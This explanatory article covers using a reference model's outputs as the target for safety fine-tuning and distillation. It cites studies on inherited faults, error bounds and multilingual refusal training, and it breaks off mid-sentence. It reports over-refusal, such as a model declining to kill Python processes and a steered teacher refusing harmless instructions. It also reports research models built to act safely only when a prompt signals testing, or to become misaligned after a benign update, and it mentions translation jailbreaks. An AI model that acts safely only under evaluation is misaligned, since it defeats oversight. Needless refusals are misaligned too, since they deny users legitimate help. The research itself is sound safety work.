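# Using another model's behavior as the specification for a safety update

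## How one model's behavior becomes the target for another

A developer who wants a language model to handle harmful requests better can write rules for it or train it to imitate a better-behaved model. The second method is common in safety work. In the usual recipe, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes it, the developer prompts a larger model, discards the answers that a safety classifier rejects, and trains the smaller model on the rest. The larger model's answers serve as the specification, so the developer does not have to define a good answer to a harmful request beyond whatever standard the classifier applies.

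The reference model is the model whose behavior serves as the target. It is also called the teacher when it supplies training answers or probabilities. The student is the model that the developer is updating. An explicit policy is a written statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and people can check a model's behavior against it. Intended behavior is what the developer wants on each input, whether or not anyone has written it down or any model does it.

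Policies and reference models both sometimes fail to match the intended behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from 2023 in which a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server. This only means stopping some programs, but the model apologized and declined to recommend harming them. A student model trained on that answer would also learn to decline, and its training loss would fall as it did.

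### How the reference enters training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability that a model π gives to a whole answer y after a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

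Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and answers to make each token of the chosen answers more probable. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log π over those tokens. To teach refusal, developers mix harmful prompts, each with a refusal as its target, into ordinary examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training data was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

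Fine-tuning becomes distillation when the targets come from another model. In the simplest version, that model (the teacher) writes an answer to each prompt, and the model being trained (the student) learns from it as it would from a human's answer. This requires only the text, so it works even when the teacher is available only through a company's interface that doesn't expose its internal probabilities. But a single sampled answer doesn't show how likely the teacher was to give it. If the teacher refuses a borderline request nine times in ten, the student sees either a refusal or a compliance, not the 90% refusal rate.

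A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them token by token. If the teacher writes the training text, the student is never corrected on mistakes that only it would make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used the on-policy form with an unusual teacher, the small model SafeLM-1.7B. Its makers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusal dialogues and educational articles. The students were ordinary models of the same size or larger. Each student generated continuations of safety prompts, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward SafeLM's at every position. A second loss term on general instruction data protected the student's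 other abilities.

The reference can also hold an update back. In reinforcement learning the student writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which Lambert notes is most often the instruction-tuned model from the preceding stage:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (divergence of student from reference)

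The constant λ sets how strongly the anchor pulls the student toward the reference. If every possible answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the student does best by matching the reference exactly on that prompt, including its faults. The reference therefore serves as the specification wherever the reward doesn't favor one answer over another.

A judge model scores or ranks the student's answers rather than providing answers to copy, and those judgments become the training signal. In some methods, the judge's prompt includes written principles, with constitutional training the best-known example.

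The reference model can be weaker than the student, or it can be an earlier version of the student. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses two teachers to repair a model that has lost its safety training. The original aligned version is the teacher on harmful prompts, and the later version, which is less safe but more skilled, is the teacher on the tasks it has learned since.

### Measuring the distance between two models

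Matching and anchoring both need a number for how far apart two models are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. People often call it a distance, but its value depends on which distribution comes first.

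Take a harmful request with just two possible outcomes, refusal and compliance. The reference refuses with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5. From reference to student, the direction usually called forward,

D(reference‖student) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats.

In the reverse direction,

D(student‖reference) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats.

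The reverse figure is larger because it weights each outcome by how often the student produces it, and the student complies half the time, while the reference rarely does.

The two directions also pull toward different students. Suppose the student goes on to refuse every time. The forward divergence is now infinite, since the student gives zero probability to something the reference does one time in ten. The reverse divergence is only about 0.105 nats. Forward KL thus punishes a student for dropping anything in the reference's repertoire, while reverse KL lets it settle on the reference's favorite response and ignore the rest. Fine-tuning on a teacher's sampled answers amounts to minimizing the forward divergence, as Lambert shows. On-policy distillation normally minimizes the reverse one, and the anchoring penalty uses it too. (Real training computes the divergence over a vocabulary of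 many thousands of tokens, or over the likeliest few, and adds it up across every position in the answer.)

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the reference is right. AllSpark Team's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) warns that under reverse KL, a confidently wrong teacher can produce a strong update in the wrong direction. It proposes testing the teacher's reliability on each prompt before using its supervision. Students trained this way outperformed those trained with ordinary on-policy distillation in all six single-domain comparisons, which covered mathematics, code and instruction following. A program can often check whether an answer is correct in mathematics and code, but someone has to decide what counts as a correct response to a borderline request before it can be checked.

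### The case for a model and the case for a policy

People who train on a reference model have a good reason to distrust rules, as written policies largely acknowledge. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's policy to a written constitution, which cannot foresee every case and needs something like case law to settle the messy ones. A reference model, by contrast, gives some answer to any prompt, including those no policy writer thought of.

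Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of one from a frontier model at less than a cent. Lambert also thinks strong models now write better training answers than most people can supply at scale. Shang and colleagues argue that because building safety into pretraining is expensive, it makes sense to do it once, in a small model, and pass the result on to other models.

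A developer can also test a reference model before relying on it, whereas a policy can't be tested this way until someone has trained or prompted a model with it. Shang and colleagues added ordinary safety fine-tuning to SafeLM and found that it gave unsafe answers 0.16% of the time on four benchmarks of harmful requests. The rate rose to 0.80% after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, a step that often erodes safety.

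One argument for writing the policy down is that people can then dispute it. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as something that users, researchers and policymakers can "read, inspect, and debate," and as a public target that helps people tell a bug from a feature. If a policy tells the model to help with harmless technical questions, a critic can cite that clause to show that the refusal to kill Python processes, discussed earlier, is a violation. The same refusal by the student counts as success if the only specification is a reference model that also refuses. A written policy is also easier to amend, because its writers can change one sentence and everyone can see the edit, whereas altering a reference model's behavior takes more training, which may change other behavior too.

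A written policy also gives evaluators a list of things to check. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They caution against reading much into the absolute scores, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

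Developers can also train a model from the document. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of compliant and violating answers from sampled sets of policy rules. A developer can repeat this process when the rules change. Average compliance across ten such rule sets rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B.

These projects still used model behavior, however. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers in Guo and Wolfe's evaluation, and in Specalign the target model itself wrote the compliant training answers with the rules in its prompt. So in practice, projects usually use both a document and a model. The document gives people a standard outside the models that they can use to overrule the models' judgments, and Guo and Wolfe did something similar when they checked each grading rubric against human labels. But the document guarantees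 little by itself. Lambert says a major unknown is how much effort developers put into making models follow their specifications.

### Inherited, created and lost behavior

When a student misbehaves after such an update, the reference is only one possible cause. An inherited fault is a departure from intended behavior that the student acquires from the reference. *Imprinting* (2026) isolates this effect by training students on the outputs of two kinds of teacher, one inclined to accept a risk of human harm for a practical goal and one inclined to avoid it. The students moved in opposite directions, each toward its own teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), which studied neural networks in general, found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so when the training relies more on the teacher.

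Other faults come from the training itself. Shang and colleagues found one that occurs when the teacher and student split text into tokens differently. When they paired the two models' tokens by position, whether or not the tokens covered the same words, a Llama-3.2-3B student gave unsafe answers to 23.58% of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning. The rate was 18.74% after ordinary safety training without a teacher. The teacher's own rate was only 0.80%, so the student can't have copied the extra unsafe answers from it. Aligning the tokens properly lowered the student's rate to 11.57%.

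In many cases, it is harder to tell whether a student inherited unsafe behavior from its teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless instruction data made all three students less safe on most benchmarks. Comparing each student before and after distillation shows the decline, but determining whether the student inherited it also requires the teacher's rate of unsafe responses on the same prompts.

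Good behavior can also fail to transfer fully. The on-policy students of Shang and colleagues stayed much safer through later fine-tuning than conventionally trained ones. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's rate of unsafe answers rose to 5.16%, compared with 14.16% after ordinary safety training, but this was still over six times the teacher's rate. When at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the student lost its advantage over ordinary training, while the teacher stayed considerably safer than both. A test run straight after distillation would have missed the gap between student and teacher, because both then gave unsafe answers 0.16% of the time. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) describes the general hazard that a student can keep the style of a refusal, or a good overall safety score, but lose resistance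 to jailbreaks or the ability to tell which requests it shouldn't refuse.

A teacher's faults can also fail to transfer to its student, and some methods depend on this. SafeLM averaged 27.42% on four tests of general ability, but its same-sized student kept 48.20%, partly because a separate loss term protected those skills. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026), a version of the model steered toward refusal, refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. A student that copied it faithfully would have been useless, but its students showed no over-refusal, meaning they did not decline harmless requests.

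## What a reference model's answers leave undetermined

A student can match its reference on every training prompt and still behave differently on a new one. Suppose a developer cares about 1,000 borderline prompts, each of which a model either answers or refuses, and collects the reference's choice on 100 of them. Then 2⁹⁰⁰ policies fit the data perfectly, and nothing in the data favors the reference's own policy over the rest. How the student extends the pattern to the other 900 prompts depends on its pretraining, its architecture and the training algorithm.

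These tendencies often help, since a model that has learned to refuse instructions for making one poison will probably refuse them for another. But they don't determine a single way to extend the reference answers to new requests. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that perform about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It concludes that all but the simplest tasks allow this to some extent, and that determining how a model should behave on unfamiliar data requires more information about the task. For instance, adding rotated copies of the training images may help a classifier identify flowers but not traffic signs, so someone has to know whether orientation matters. In a safety update, someone has to know which features of a request should matter. A policy clause can state these features directly, while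 a list of answers gives only indirect evidence of them.

### Models that a fixed test can't tell apart

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the problem for safety testing and calls it normative indistinguishability. A model gives probability π(a | h, z) to an action a after an interaction history h. The signal z is anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The theorem assumes that the tester sees only a finite set of interactions, that models can condition their behavior on z, and that two models exist that behave identically in those interactions but differently outside them. No test confined to those interactions can then tell the two models apart, however the tester scores the results.

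In the proof, the probability of any test record is a product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies, averaged over z. The tester's probabilities are the same for both models, and the models' reply probabilities are equal by assumption, so the products are equal. The proof rests mainly on the last assumption, which posits the pair of models that the conclusion is about. The theorem makes the problem precise, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are. Santos-Grueiro denies that the theorem makes testing useless or implies that compliant models are deceptive.

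Training data made from a fixed set of a reference model's answers also covers only a finite set of interactions, so two students can reproduce every answer and still differ on any other input.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while a second does so only where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

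Santos-Grueiro also built a language model with such a switch, by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a refusal label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a compliance label when it indicated deployment. It printed the correct label on every held-out prompt. When the system prompts were paraphrased, it printed the correct label only 15.9% of the time, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of this training as a sign that a preference for simple solutions won't reliably rule out such models. But the training data explicitly required the switch, so the experiment shows that a model can learn one and is only weak evidence that ordinary distillation would produce one.

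The paper gives a limit on how much a model's behavior can shift between testing and deployment. Suppose testing and deployment are equally likely beforehand, and everything the model sees carries I nats of information about which one it is in. The probability of any kind of response can then differ by at most √(2I) between the two. If I is 0.02, that is 20 percentage points. Developers can lower I, and so tighten the limit, by making test prompts look more like real traffic.

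Two models that give the same answers may still respond differently to further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* demonstrates language models that pass standard black-box tests of privacy, jailbreak safety and honesty, then become severely misaligned after a single benign update. Larger models had more capacity to hide such behavior. These results show only that such models can exist, but a milder gap opened unintentionally between SafeLM and its student after further fine-tuning.

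### Bounding the student's errors

For a given distribution of prompts, two measurements narrow down how often the student can depart from the intended behavior. Let A be the student, B the reference and I the intended behavior, and let d(X, Y) be the share of prompts on which X and Y respond differently, such as when one refuses and the other complies.

If the student departs from the intended behavior on some prompt, then either it differs from the reference there or the reference is itself wrong there. So d(A,I) can't exceed d(B,I) + d(A,B). By the same argument, d(B,I) can't exceed d(A,B) + d(A,I), and d(A,B) can't exceed d(A,I) + d(B,I). Rearranging these gives a lower limit too:

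|d(B,I) − d(A,B)| ≤ d(A,I) ≤ d(B,I) + d(A,B)

If a reference model errs on 3% of prompts and a student differs from it on 2%, the student's error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Out of 1,000 prompts, the reference gets 30 wrong and the student differs from it on 20. The student gets 10 wrong if all 20 differences correct the reference's errors, and 50 wrong if all 20 are errors on prompts the reference handled properly.

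The student's error rate within this range depends on which of the reference's answers it disagrees with. If the disagreements are random and every response is either a refusal or a compliance, the expected error rate is 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.88%. That is close to the worst case, because most of a good reference's answers are right, so most random disagreements replace a right answer with a wrong one.

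The bound also means that a student can avoid a bad reference's mistakes only by disagreeing with it. The students in *SafeSteer* avoided over-refusal only by disagreeing with their steered teacher on nearly all the harmless instructions, so high agreement on those instructions would have been a sign of failure. But agreement is easier to measure than d(B,I), because a developer can run both models without judging which response was right.

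All three rates are averages, so they can be low even if the reference handles one kind of prompt badly. Suppose 5% of prompts are in a language that the reference's safety training barely covered, and it errs on 40% of them. These errors add only 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percentage points to its overall error rate. If it errs on about 1% of everything else, the total is the same 3% as before.

The bound is almost useless inside the slice. If a student differs from the reference on 2% of all prompts, those differences could all fall within the slice and affect 40% of its prompts. The student's error rate there could then be anywhere from 0% to 80%. An exact copy of the reference would err on 40% of the slice but only 3% of all prompts. Detecting this requires separate error rates for different kinds of prompts, with enough prompts of each kind to catch a rare fault.

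### How small copying errors compound

The bound treats prompts as separate, but in a long conversation or a task with many steps, a model's earlier outputs become part of its later inputs. The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's errors can compound, and their bound on the losses grows with the square of the task's length.

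Suppose the copier errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations the expert encountered. An error may take it into a situation the demonstrations never covered, and it may then keep making mistakes until the task ends. An error at step t of a T-step task can therefore mean mistakes on all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Adding these up over the task gives roughly εT²/2 expected mistakes when ε is small. With an error rate of 0.1% and 50 steps, that is about 1.25 mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.05 if errors never led to further errors.

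*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general guarantee that the copier's extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε, and notes that some problems do show this quadratic growth. The guarantee improves if the expert could recover from the copier's mistakes. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterward, a copier with error rate ε adds at most uTε, provided that ε is measured in the situations the copier itself reaches.

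Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to lower that rate. It runs the copier, records what the expert would have done in each situation the copier reached, adds these examples to the training data and trains again. On-policy distillation uses the same idea, with a teacher model as the expert and a student model as the copier. But both methods depend on the teacher behaving well in the situations the student reaches. A teacher that refuses harmful requests from the first word may never have had to back out of a half-written harmful answer, and a developer who tested only its complete answers wouldn't know how well it would do so.

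Later theory weakened the case that the reward lost by copying written demonstrations must grow quadratically with task length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed copying with the logarithmic loss, which language-model fine-tuning also minimizes. When the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and the copier uses one set of parameters for every step, the upper bound on lost reward for a given number of demonstrations grows only linearly with task length. If the total reward is fixed, the bound doesn't grow with length. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lost reward didn't increase with task length, and the results of simplified language-generation tests were mostly consistent with this.

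A language model uses one set of parameters throughout, which is encouraging. But it usually samples its answers at random, and Foster and colleagues prove that for random experts, quadratic dependence can be unavoidable unless a condition resembling recoverability holds. Their main analysis also assumes that the copier could represent the expert exactly. They consider the extension to other cases straightforward, but a small student of a much larger teacher would still have whatever error comes from being unable to match it.

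### Copying the action but not the reason

A model that learns by copying can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the light. On the road, it then brakes only when the light is already on. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

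Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver won't reveal the fault, because the light and the braking are still correlated in them. The correlation breaks only when the network's own actions determine whether the light comes on.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control tasks by giving the copier its previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The copiers reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, the copier with the extra input had lower held-out error but a worse score than the copier without it.

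In another group's driving experiments, a model trained to imitate demonstrations predicted them better when it was given the car's recent path. But it covered only about 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for a model without that information, and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

This fault can be harmless for a long time. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a coffee cup by looking at the bowl beside it, which works as long as the bowl stays there. Similarly, if every training prompt containing the word "kill" is harmful and the reference refuses it, a student could learn to refuse any prompt with that word. It would then refuse requests to kill Python processes, even if the reference had always handled them correctly. Held-out prompts from the same collection wouldn't expose the fault.

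De Haan and colleagues propose changing the possible cues and seeing what the expert does. With n candidate cues, there are 2ⁿ combinations that might drive the expert's actions. They train one network that can act on any of these combinations, find situations where the combinations lead to different actions, and ask the expert about those. Where no expert is available, they run the network with different combinations and compare the rewards. A developer who can query the reference model could do much the same by altering one feature of a prompt at a time, such as keeping the word "kill" but changing its object from a person to a program.

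Training on judgments doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes later work on three robot tasks, which found the same confusion in reward functions learned from pairwise preferences, even with many comparisons.

### Why safe behavior is harder to copy to new tasks

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behavior is particularly hard to extend from known tasks to new ones because safety makes the right behavior depend on the task in a more complicated way. They compared students of a safe teacher with students of a teacher that performs the same tasks but ignores safety.

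They first prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which the state x of a system changes according to

next state = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for different departures of the state from zero, while a fixed matrix R sets the cost of actions. For each task there is a controller K(Q), a matrix that turns the current state into an action. The unsafe teacher's controller is best on average. The safe teacher's is best against the worst disturbances within a fixed limit. The student has to learn the map from Q to K(Q), and the theory assumes that it has already learned the training tasks perfectly.

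The difficulty measure is the map's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that produced it. When this constant is large, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so an example of one may reveal little about the other. The main theorem is

Lip(safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(unsafe).

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and α ≤ 1 measures how closely A, B and R reach their extremes in the same direction. The proof requires that ‖A‖ be small enough, that the system's fixed matrices share a set of axes, and that a milder technical condition hold.

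The factor in brackets can be arbitrarily large, but when it falls below one, the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, values that Slutzky and colleagues use in simulations, the factor is about 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 and only 0.7 when ‖A‖ is 0.35. In those simulations, the safe map consistently had the larger estimated constant, even in random systems that broke the theorem's assumptions. Earlier theory links this constant to the difficulty of generalizing, but it is only a proxy.

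The experiments measured generalization directly. For the linear system and a simulated quadcopter (a four-rotor drone), the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. For customer management, it is the percentage of the student's actions that don't exactly match the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
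|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In the quadcopter experiment, the task was to fly to a given target. One safe teacher learned to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and another trained against an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and then faced 10 new ones. On the new targets, the safe students' actions typically deviated from their teachers' by 12% to 14%, compared with 5% for the unsafe student. Slutzky and colleagues kept only runs in which both the safe and unsafe students had fitted their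 training data closely, so this gap doesn't come from a failure to learn the original targets. The deviations don't measure how often a student flew into a forbidden cube.

The customer-management experiment is closer to a safety update for a language model. The teacher was GPT-5.2, operating real customer-records software through a browser, and the student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The 30 tasks involved creating or updating records such as accounts and sales leads. The safe teacher had seven rules in its prompt. For example, it had to notify the user before saving personal information and warn about a phone number without exactly ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date. The researchers planted invalid values at random so that the rules would often apply. They trained students on 24 tasks and held out six. The students did not receive the rules and had to infer them from the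 teacher's actions.

On fresh examples of the trained tasks, the two kinds of student differed by less than one percentage point. On the six new tasks they differed by nine points, almost entirely because the safe teacher's students got worse. The teacher had followed the rules on those tasks too, as its instructions required, so the students' errors didn't come from the teacher. The students had learned what a safe agent does on 24 tasks, but not enough of the underlying rule to apply it to the other six.

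The size of that gap is uncertain because six tasks is a small sample. Exact matching may also overstate the gap, since the safe teacher writes warnings to the user and a student may be marked wrong for giving the right warning in different words. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between them. Their comparison does not show how much of the gap would remain if the student received the seven written rules along with the demonstrations.

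## Training on the reference model's written answers

The students in the customer-management experiment saw what their teacher did, but not the rules it followed. Students trained on a reference model's written answers are in the same position. The developer chooses prompts, collects the answers, filters them and fine-tunes the student on the rest. With the filter included, the cross-entropy loss in *ThinkSafe* is the average, over prompts x and teacher answers y, of

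−log π(y | x) × accept(x, y),

where π is the student and accept(x, y) is 1 if a safety classifier passes the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

### What each step settles

Each of these steps settles something that a policy would have to state, even though nobody has to write a rule. The choice of prompts determines which situations the update covers. If every prompt is harmful, the data contain no examples of requests that look suspicious but deserve an answer, so nothing in the data limits how far the refusals spread. Developers usually add harmless prompts for this reason, and by choosing the proportion they in effect decide how much helpfulness to give up for caution.

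The answers also depend on how the developer asks for them. *ThinkSafe* uses a frozen copy of the student as the reference. It adds an instruction before each harmful prompt telling the reference that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then leaves the instruction out of the training data. Whoever sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless therefore decided what the student should refuse, and the reference mostly supplied the reasoning and wording.

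A classifier used to filter out harmful answers will normally pass a refusal of a harmless request, and it can't catch a trait that the text doesn't visibly express. Filtering can also leave data that come mostly from prompts the model already handled well. One published protocol draws five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the classifier passes all five. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the prompt survives with probability α⁵, which is 59% when α is 0.9 and 3% when α is 0.5. When *ThinkSafe* applied this rule to Qwen3-8B's own answers, the model's average failure rate across three tests of harmfulness and one of over-refusal rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after.

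Even the formatting of the training examples affects how safe the model is afterward. Chat models use special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* includes a comparison in which the researchers fine-tuned models on a public set of harmless instructions and answers without a teacher, so any loss of safety can't have come from one. Gemma-2-2B-IT gave unsafe answers to 16% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before training, 29% after training without the chat markers, and 53% after training with them, although the instructions and answers were the same. On a second benchmark, however, the same model was less safe when trained without the markers than with them.

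### Refusals in ten languages

Safety training has concentrated on English, and translating a harmful request into another language can get past it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by fine-tuning three open models on replies from o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that handled such requests well. They sent it 28,190 safety-test prompts in ten languages and didn't filter its replies. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices, here about 0.5% of the total.

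The test used 3,150 prompts from a different collection, also in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The jailbreak success rate is the percentage of all answers labeled unsafe. The table shows this rate before and after training, with languages grouped by how much text exists for training models in them. English is included only in the overall figure.

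| Model | Overall | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen. Gemma averaged 19.7% over five runs, and Qwen averaged 8.6%. Llama's four runs ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%, on both sides of its original rate, so its change was not statistically significant. In three of those runs, Llama still gave fewer safe answers, about 71%, down from 77%, because more of its replies were invalid.

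Qwen's result is also harder to interpret because 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid before training, and an incoherent answer can't count as a successful jailbreak. Training made its answers in Swahili and Javanese more coherent, and the unsafe share rose as the invalid share fell. Part of the increase may therefore come from prompts Qwen had never refused. Such answers still harm users, but they aren't caused by a lost refusal.

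The result doesn't seem to depend on LoRA or on very small students. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's parameters, its rate was 19.8%. Llama-2-13B's rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% and Gemma-3-12B's from 4.8% to 11.6%, while Qwen3-14B's rose by less than one percentage point. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o, the judge, labeled 150 unsafe and human raters labeled 136 unsafe, though similar totals don't guarantee agreement on individual answers.

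### Boundary answers

Many of o1-mini's replies weren't plain refusals. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it mentioned motorways and lower unemployment, then explained why nobody can separate those policies from a genocidal regime. Zhang and colleagues call this a boundary answer, a safe answer that discusses a sensitive subject closely enough to resemble a harmful one. After training, Gemma answered the same question in the same measured tone. It said some of Hitler's ideas had touched on themes that resonated with Germans, then listed nationalism, anti-communism and anti-Semitism among his ideas, though it called the anti-Semitism deeply racist.

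The researchers had another model sort all the teacher's replies. It labeled 57.2% of them simple refusals, 33.1% boundary answers and 9.7% neither, a group that could include incoherent replies and ones that complied with a harmful request. The researchers then trained the students again on only the simple refusals. The arithmetic scores below come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. All figures are percentages.

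| Student | Measure | Before training | All replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Jailbreak success | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arithmetic | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jailbreak success | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Arithmetic | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak success | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

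Removing the other replies made all three students safer than training on everything, and made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally. This is good evidence that the selection of answers matters, but weaker evidence that boundary answers in particular reduce safety, because the second run also dropped the 2,734 replies labeled neither. If many of those complied with harmful requests, training on them would have taught unsafe behavior directly. The boundary label is also broad, covering risky subject matter as well as lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, which earlier work had linked to lost safety. A cleaner test would compare removing only the boundary answers with removing an equal number of answers at random.

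Training only on simple refusals can also lower the jailbreak rate by making the student refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks and arithmetic but not harmless requests that look harmful. One method that *ThinkSafe* tested, training a model on refusals preceded by a fixed line of reasoning, raised Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 5.2% to 83.6%.

### Copied weaknesses or lost abilities

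Zhang and colleagues suggest that two other processes contributed. One is that distillation amplified weaknesses already present in o1-mini. Their data don't establish this. The teacher, o1-mini, gave about 98 unsafe answers on the test (3.1%), while Gemma's total rose from about 158 to about 680. Even if Gemma's new failures included every prompt that o1-mini answered unsafely, more than 420 of them would be on prompts that o1-mini answered safely. Gemma might have learned a more general weakness from unsafe replies in the training data, but showing that would require comparing the kinds of prompts on which the two models fail, or retraining with only the teacher's unsafe replies removed.

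Their other suggestion is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages what a network learned earlier. The drop of roughly 5 to 8 points in arithmetic fits this explanation, and it persisted without the boundary answers. The drop doesn't prove that the refusals disappeared through the same process. Still, forgetting is the more plausible of the two explanations, because the Gemma model became less safe after training on harmless instructions with no teacher involved.

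Some of the damage may come from the unfamiliarity of another model's answers. *ThinkSafe* gives a formula for this. Suppose that a student currently gives an acceptable answer to some prompt with probability α, and that a developer trains it toward a target distribution containing only acceptable answers. Then

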